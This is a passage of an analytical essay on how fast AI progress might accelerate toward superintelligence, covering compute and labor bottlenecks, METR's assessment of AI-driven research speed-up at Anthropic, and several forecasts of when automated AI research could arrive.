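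A commenter on the post objects that human research may be the wrong thing to measure. AI might become able to do something people can't easily scale up, such as developing in months a body of theory that would take humans a thousand years. The returns to human research would then be little help in predicting what happened next. The post's author replies that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large number of people, so human data should still help predict the start. Both could be right, in which case a low *r* today would make an explosion less likely when AI first takes over the research, but more capable AI could still set one off later.

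## What could slow progress without anyone deciding to?

AI progress could slow down even if every company kept trying to build stronger systems. AI researchers might lack chips for their experiments, or have to wait for people to check their work. Some skills may require experience that no AI has, and companies could run short of electricity or money. Most of these limits would only delay superintelligence, but progress might stop short of it if current training methods can't teach good judgment, or if better software stops helping once companies stop adding compute.

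### Chips for experiments

AI companies test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If a million AI agents joined a company's research staff but the company had no spare chips, they could choose experiments more carefully but couldn't run many more. How much they helped would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists have a standard formula for this. Let *L* be research labor, human and AI together, let *K* be the compute for experiments, and set both to 1 today. In one version, the pace of research is

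(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*)^(−1).

When *L* is 1, the pace is 1. Ten times as much labor raises it to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. However large *L* becomes, the 0.5/*K* term remains, so the pace can never exceed 2 without more compute.

The cap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for the other when prices change. The formula above uses an elasticity of 0.5, so if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, the company uses only about 0.5% more compute per worker. For any elasticity *σ* below 1, the cap is 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) if labor and compute start out equally important. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the cap from 2 to 16.

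| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |

These caps limit the speed of research, not how capable AI can become. Doubling the compute doubles the cap, so every new data center raises it. But a low elasticity would rule out the most sudden scenarios. Forethought's simulations typically begin with software improving eight times as fast as before, which is possible on existing chips only if the elasticity is at least 0.75.

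### Attempts to measure the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the main attempt to measure how easily compute and labor can replace each other in AI research. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies shifted their budgets toward it, which suggests that the two replace each other easily. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.6, which would mean that a shortage of compute could never cap the pace of research.

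Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a company's biggest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. In this version the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

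The data can't show which version is right, and Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also didn't know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024, and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time, but nobody knows whether it did.

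Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the same values held for AI research and compute stayed fixed, additional AI labor could raise the pace of research to at most about 2 to 100 times its current level, depending on the estimate. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit research to about five times its current pace.

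Forethought expects a higher cap in AI research. The economic estimates come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to AI research means extrapolating beyond the data, as with the returns to research. They also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. If that is right, the cap must be at least sixfold.

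Forethought also has a good reply to the idea that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer such experiments, but software progress didn't slow down.

However, this doesn't show that progress would continue if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that software efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Some improvements apparently pay off only at large scale. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

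*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* any further does nothing. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would be stuck until somebody built more data centers. Real progress probably depends less on scale than this, since small models have improved too.

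Forethought very tentatively estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by at least 100,000 within a year. If companies can make up for a shortage of chips with talent, that would suggest compute isn't a tight limit, and *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* reports that Anthropic has done this in recent years. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so they compete with experiments for them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

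### The slowest part of the process

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a change to some software takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If agents could write it instantly, the change would still take two hours, so the process could never become more than five times as fast.

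Anthropic reported such a bottleneck in code review. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and people couldn't review it that quickly. Claude now also automatically reviews proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. If an automated reviewer could safely do half the reviewing in the example above, the limit would rise from five to ten.

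Human review evidently didn't remain a bottleneck for long. Citing Anthropic's October securities filing, Infobae reported that the company's code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. That figure certainly overstates the gain in useful work, but human review did not stop the company from adding code.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. The rest includes finding out what customers need, planning, testing and maintenance. If a third of the job became eight times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole job would become only 1.4 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

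People might benefit more from faster coding by choosing projects that use more code. METR (2026) considered a formula that allows for this, in which research output is (code)^*β* × (everything else)^(1 − *β*), where *β* is the share of time spent on coding. With a *β* of one third, writing code eight times as fast would double output. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gains in the value of their work were only 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

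People can't speed up their supervision of agents indefinitely either. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that running three or four agents at once is a large gain, but that few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He therefore expected in March 2026 that progress would look closer to a straight line than an exponential. So far, the growth of METR's time horizons has sped up, which is evidence against his forecast, but they mostly cover tasks a computer can check.

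Under Amdahl's law, the share of research that only humans can do limits how much AI can speed up the whole. This would slow AI development permanently only if that share stayed fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, and the share only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. If that share fell from 20% to 2%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 5x to 50x. Chan and colleagues cite a result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

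Training runs may be harder to speed up than human work, since they can take three months or more. If a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, including three months of training, doing everything else instantly would make the process only four times as fast. Companies can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

### Judgment that no program can grade

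Current AI agents are poor at judging what to research, and this could keep slowing progress even after any chip shortage ends. Training works best when a program can score each attempt, which is hard to do for research judgment. It is unclear whether the same training methods can teach it.

Research decisions eventually get feedback, because somebody runs the experiment. An agent could predict which of a thousand small ideas would work, test them all, and learn from its mistakes. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI can already predict more accurately than experts which ideas will work. But feedback becomes scarce as experiments get bigger. A company that finished four large training runs a year would learn only four times a year whether a large run had been worth doing.

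Better judgment might also appear as a side effect of other training. Anthropic notes that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and working out what people believe, and later became good at both. Research taste could improve in the same way.

Lambert is doubtful. *State of play of AI progress*, his April 2025 Interconnects essay, argues that AI improves mainly in the areas developers choose to work on. When a new benchmark comes out, companies pay for training data that closely resembles it, and scores rise sharply. Each further task costs more to solve, and ability grows unevenly, one area at a time. Lambert also thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which no single score captures. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training is getting the final 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something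 else.

Narayanan regards creativity as the clearest example of work that nobody can score. One of his hypotheses, which he stresses needs testing, is that people improve how they represent a problem while they think about it, and that current AI can't. Since he spoke in July 2026, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI can clearly achieve a lot with checkable feedback, but a research agenda is much harder to check than a proof.

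Anthropic accepts that AI might never gain judgment from more data and compute. It would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all the leading models. Progress toward superintelligence could stop until somebody found one, and such ideas come years apart. AI might help with the search, but the search would require the judgment it lacked.

Anthropic thinks a lack of judgment in AI agents is unlikely to stall progress, because every ability it can measure has kept improving. It also argues that most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. If people supplied the remaining judgment, progress could continue as fast as they could supply it. So progress would stop only if the missing ability were essential to superintelligence and neither agents nor human researchers could find a way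 to build it.

### Experience of the real world

An AI might be excellent at AI research and still know little about running a company or winning an election. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that it couldn't learn these things inside a data center, however clever it became. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests without becoming superintelligent.

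The argument starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it practices. Much recent progress comes from specially built training tasks. At one supplier, an engineer spends about a week building each task to fix a single weakness. Programming is unusually easy to practice because the internet is full of code, which is the work itself. For most other work, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

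Even a more efficient learner would need some data, and Reed thinks that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. For example, nobody has published records of millions of business negotiations with every step and result.

An AI that practices in simulation can't tell whether the simulation rewards the right behavior if it has never seen the real task. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Simulation also can't supply information that doesn't exist until people act. For example, a company can find out whether customers will buy a new product only by offering it, because customers may not know their own preferences. Reed concludes that broad superintelligence will require slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy.

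One reply is that AI could learn on the job, as people do. It wouldn't have to know how to negotiate before deployment if it could learn after a few attempts. Reed answers that researchers couldn't design such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, because developers already have thousands of different tasks in software, science and games, and they could check how quickly a learner picks up ones it has never seen. It's uncertain whether that skill would carry over to politics, but people also learn jobs that don't closely resemble anything they've done before.

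AI could also gather experience much faster than a person if its copies shared what they learned. A million copies working for one week would accumulate about 19,000 years of experience. But adding copies wouldn't make results arrive sooner, so the delay would be longest for work whose results take years to appear, such as making ten-year investments.

Reed claims that deployment will determine much of the timing of superintelligence, not that superintelligence is impossible. Companies are already deploying agents widely, so some of the delay from deployment is passing now. An AI that had automated AI research might need much less additional experience than today's systems would.

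### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They compare its importance to that of the industrial revolution, but they think its effects depend on people building products, adopting them and reorganizing their work, and that the last stage takes decades. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. Redesigning factories around electricity took about 40 years.

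In the July keynote, Narayanan argues that people use AI less than its abilities would suggest partly because it is unreliable. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could automate work with the first kind of agent but not the second, and ordinary benchmarks don't distinguish them. Over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically, but the team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

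Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and he takes that possibility seriously. But he expects self-improvement mainly to raise speed and efficiency, which computers can measure, and he denies that superintelligence would automatically follow. New medicines would still need clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years, and chaos would still prevent precise weather forecasts a year ahead.

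These are good reasons to expect AI to change the world slowly, but weaker reasons to expect its abilities to stop growing. An AI could be superintelligent even if its first drug was still in trials, and even if it failed at impossible tasks.

Narayanan's other reply is that better AI also makes people more capable, so people working with AI could stay ahead of AI working alone. That would only work if people kept adding something useful. Anthropic's experience with code review suggests that people can also become the slowest part of the process, which gives competing companies a reason to remove them.

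Slow adoption could still hold back capability indirectly. If businesses buy less AI, developers have less money for chips and less of the experience that Reed thinks they need.

### Electricity, chips and money

The supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The electricity supply can't grow nearly that fast. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI accounts for about three quarters of that increase. The agency also expects delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment.

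If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, it would increase almost 400-fold in five years. Even if AI's electricity use rose tenfold in that time, chips would have to do about 40 times as much work per unit of energy. Growth will therefore probably slow before 2030 unless chips improve extraordinarily quickly. The projection is based on governments' stated policies, so it isn't a physical maximum. Slower growth would also still add a lot of computing power.

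Local opposition to data centers has been a smaller obstacle so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The four largest technology spenders now invest roughly that much in six weeks.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on the sum of the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. If their spending kept growing at that rate, about 80% a year, it would reach almost $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual US GDP. Spending can't grow like that for long unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster. The economist Basil Halperin calls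 this problem running out of GDP.

Investors could lose patience much sooner. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had already left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they take in. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Two flat months don't establish a trend, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. But a company losing this much depends on investors expecting much larger revenues.

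A compute shortage might affect AI research less than other uses of AI. In a newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic summarizes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that compute could become at least ten times as expensive for a time, because AI systems would put it to such valuable use. Uses like generating short videos would become unaffordable. A company that expected its automated researchers to produce a breakthrough would have a strong reason to keep them running.

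A financial crash would probably cause a delay, too. Companies would still have most of their chips, and their researchers could keep improving software. The delay could turn into a plateau if software improvements depend on ever larger training runs, because without money for those runs, the gains from better ideas would also run out. That plateau would last only until chips became cheaper or investors returned.

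## How soon do measurements and forecasts say it would end?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Rough calculations based on that forecast suggest the intermediate period would end between 2028 and 2030. The forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Nobody has published better evidence on this question, but Anthropic has kept secret most of what METR saw.

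### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try those models itself, Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

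METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The scores of newer, unreleased models strengthen this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that these scores don't fit the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could argue for that view. METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

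The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, but the result also depends on how the index spaces out difficulty. Benchmarks can show that one task is harder than another, but how much harder depends partly on assumptions. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they have fewer tasks hard enough to measure the newest models.

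When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, perhaps because the company had a slow stretch before late 2025. The true speed-up would then be smaller than 1.9. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

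METR weighed this together with evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. At 1.3 times, a year of work would bring about four extra months of progress, and at 3 times it would bring two extra years. METR is also unsure how far the gains extend to real-world work that is harder to specify.

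### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

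AI was still mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

The compute METR ruled out is the compute used to train models, but a company also needs compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI had made researchers much more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

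software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Forethought assumes that software used to provide half of all progress. On that assumption, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast without extra growth in training compute. To do this by itself, AI would have to multiply research labor by about 6.5. But if research compute rose along with labor, each would have to rise only 2.8-fold above its earlier trend. AI's contribution to labor alone would then make total progress 1.4 times as fast, which is about 40% of the acceleration.

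Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, which doesn't establish that the company actually increased research compute this way. It might also be fair to credit AI with the extra compute if AI was the reason for buying it. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because if half of the speed-up came from extra chips for experiments, better AI alone would not produce the next speed-up.

### What outsiders can't check

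Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR can't publish its estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, or details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

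METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered, so the public version is unlikely to reverse METR's actual views. But someone with the full evidence might still interpret it differently from METR, which writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% estimate is especially hard to check because the reasons for it are mostly secret.

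Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. It said a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions.

Sceptics have questioned the assessment's independence. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says Anthropic commissioned it from an organization with close ties to the industry, and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. News that progress has doubled might well please investors, but Anthropic had not simply been exaggerating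 its speed, because its public estimate in August was lower than the private evidence suggested.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's figures about its own code look much more dramatic than a doubling, but they don't measure how much human work Claude replaces. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. The share was more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic, and over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing. Claude's share would be 90%, for example, if people wrote as much code as before and Claude wrote nine times that amount.

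Code per engineer is a better measure, and it had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, in an analysis for METR, worked out what that implies for a researcher's total output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and each line is as useful as before, the standard formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

so the researcher accomplishes 2.8 times as much.

Kwa also varied how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and the result changed little. The gain is 2.7-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 2.9-fold with an elasticity of 2. The gains are similar because two effects nearly cancel. When other work is hard to replace, faster coding helps less, but AI must also have sped up coding more, about 23-fold instead of 5-fold, to persuade researchers to write eight times as much code. The estimate still depends on the extra code being worth as much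 as the old code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Even if an eightfold increase in code meant a 2.8-fold gain for researchers, AI progress would speed up by less, because researchers also need compute. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress would become 1.8 times as fast. If software provides half of all progress, overall progress would become only 1.4 times as fast.

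By the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The same steps would convert that into a 6.7-fold gain for researchers and a 1.9-fold gain in total progress, the same as METR's figure for the index. The match is probably partly luck. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people request a lot of code they would never have bothered to write, and the formula counts all of it at full value.

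### What staff say about their own speed

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the pace of AI progress to the labor behind it. If AI has doubled the overall pace, software must be improving more than twice as fast, because growth in training compute hasn't sped up. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast. If labor and compute matter equally in research, labor must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is a tenfold gain in labor.

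This means every researcher does ten days' work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in each other's way.

Anthropic employees report gains of about that size. In a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. By October, informal Slack polls averaged about twelve times with the best internal model. METR calls the Slack polls very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. The polls' agreement with Cotra's tenfold estimate is encouraging, but slightly different assumptions could easily have made that estimate fivefold or twentyfold.

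People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had found such answers to be poorly calibrated. Anthropic expects that the true gain from AI in March was somewhat below fourfold.

A randomized trial would avoid this problem, but AI has become so useful that trials are hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat a trial in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably excluded the people who gain most from AI, which would bias the estimated speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure how long tasks took developers who ran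 several agents at once.

Anthropic's most direct measure of automation is the share of AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Here too, the share can rise without Claude taking over anybody's work. If people led 100 projects and Claude added 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share would be 26%.

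Forecasters still use the trend because it seems to lead to a definite end. Benjamin Todd, whose forecast Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and predicted that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through only the February and August figures would reach 90% around December 2027, but a standard S-curve through them would get there in early 2027. The last 10% might also be the work that needs the most judgment.

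### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from extra compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

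In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These estimates are all too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful. It mattered only because the public version gave readers the impression that Anthropic was safely below the threshold.

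In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The statement is therefore both a measurement and a forecast, and is good evidence that Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research a great deal, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's doubling.

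### Turning a speed-up into a date

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published new forecasts on the same day. They used a figure of about 1.7 for how many times as fast AI alone makes progress, which follows if AI causes 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. By that figure, the real world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published in 2025. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

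They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
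| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out the speed-up in progress from further automation, so their dates could be too late. Staff estimates may be too high, which would make the second date too early. The last method includes this speed-up, and its runs usually begin with AI that already has the research taste of a median human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, it gave a later date.

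These methods rely on much of the same data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates would be too early.

Filtering the model also treats METR's uncertain figure as if it were exact. If the model's 4% is right, the odds are 24 to 1 against a speed-up of at least 1.7. METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely with a speed-up that large as with a smaller one to make the chances even. A true figure of 1.3 would not have surprised METR, so the evidence may not be that strong. But the model may be a bad one, since its probability for what then seems to have happened was so low. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason it was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

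All things considered, all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows down. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top human experts arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Whether the acceleration continues

A doubling in the speed of progress over the past year could mean that progress has moved to a faster rate and will stay there, or that it will keep accelerating. In the first case, the next two years would bring four years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled every year, they would bring almost nine. The data so far are barely enough to distinguish these cases. Epoch AI, which developed the original capability index, tests for acceleration using several such curves, including a straight line with one bend and exponential growth.

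Cotra finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a similar result if software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, but Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that it can. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats the arrival of automated research and what follows as separate questions.

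On the first, Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for shorter timelines, since AI already helps more than expected and is improving faster. On the second, he divides the feedback loop into steps. More capable AI seems to add much more research labor than he had thought. The evidence that labor can make up for a lack of compute is only slightly stronger, because Anthropic's compute was still growing and a doubling is well below the limits he considers plausible. Some progress seems to have become easier for reasons other than AI, which suggests that research effort yields slightly more progress than he had believed.

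He therefore considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks "it could still go either way". This seems the more careful reading, because METR measured a company whose researchers had more chips every year, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to continue on roughly the chips it started with.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would significantly limit progress over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, sees this as one reason to take the central finding seriously despite its limitations. But METR wasn't confident that there were no such bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several of them, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at the ones that worry Davidson.

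Revenue is another measure of the pace, but it can mislead. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, the total's growth speeds up even if neither company's does. This could explain most of the apparent acceleration. OpenAI's revenue has since been roughly flat for two months.

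### Three scenarios from Anthropic

Anthropic's June essay describes three possible futures without giving dates or probabilities. In the first, the trend stalls and businesses across the economy adopt today's AI abilities. The intermediate period would then last until somebody found a way past whatever stalled the trend, which could take years. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, but would still expect large changes, with 100-person companies increasingly doing the work of 1,000 people.

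In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. This arrangement might not last long, even though people stay in charge of the research. In the model Tadepalli uses, a hundredfold increase in labor would make software improve almost 13 times as fast. Total progress would be nearly seven times as fast, so ten years' worth would take about a year and a half. But if labor is a poor substitute for compute, research might become no more than twice as fast.

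The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has forecast that AI will probably be able to do this by the end of 2028. That is a year later than most of the AI Futures Project's estimates for a superhuman AI researcher. The two milestones differ because an AI could be worth more than a company's human researchers and still need human help to build a complete successor.

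### How long the period would last

Most of these forecasts concern AI research and not superintelligence, so they don't directly give a date for the end of the intermediate period. Measured from early December 2026, they imply:

| Forecast | Milestone | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations | Superhuman AI researcher | 7 to 19 months |
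| Lifland and colleagues' overall judgment | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance of less than 13 months |
| Cotra, if the acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Clark | AI that can build its successor | Up to 25 months |
| Anthropic's first scenario | None | Until somebody overcomes the stall |

We can estimate the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence from Greenblatt's guess that about six years of progress would be enough to pass the AI Futures Project's test for research skill. At today's doubled pace, that progress would take about three years. If software improved eight times as fast as it used to, as in Forethought's typical simulation, it would take about a year and a half even without new chips. Forethought's figures imply a 20% to 60% chance that it would take a year or less.

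If a superhuman AI researcher arrived at the end of 2027, the period would end in late 2030 in the first case, in mid-2029 in the second, and during 2028 in the third. If it arrived in mid-2027, all of these dates would be six months earlier. The calculation assumes that nobody pauses and that other skills keep up with research skill. If AI remained poor at some important kinds of work, it would meet the definition of superintelligence later.

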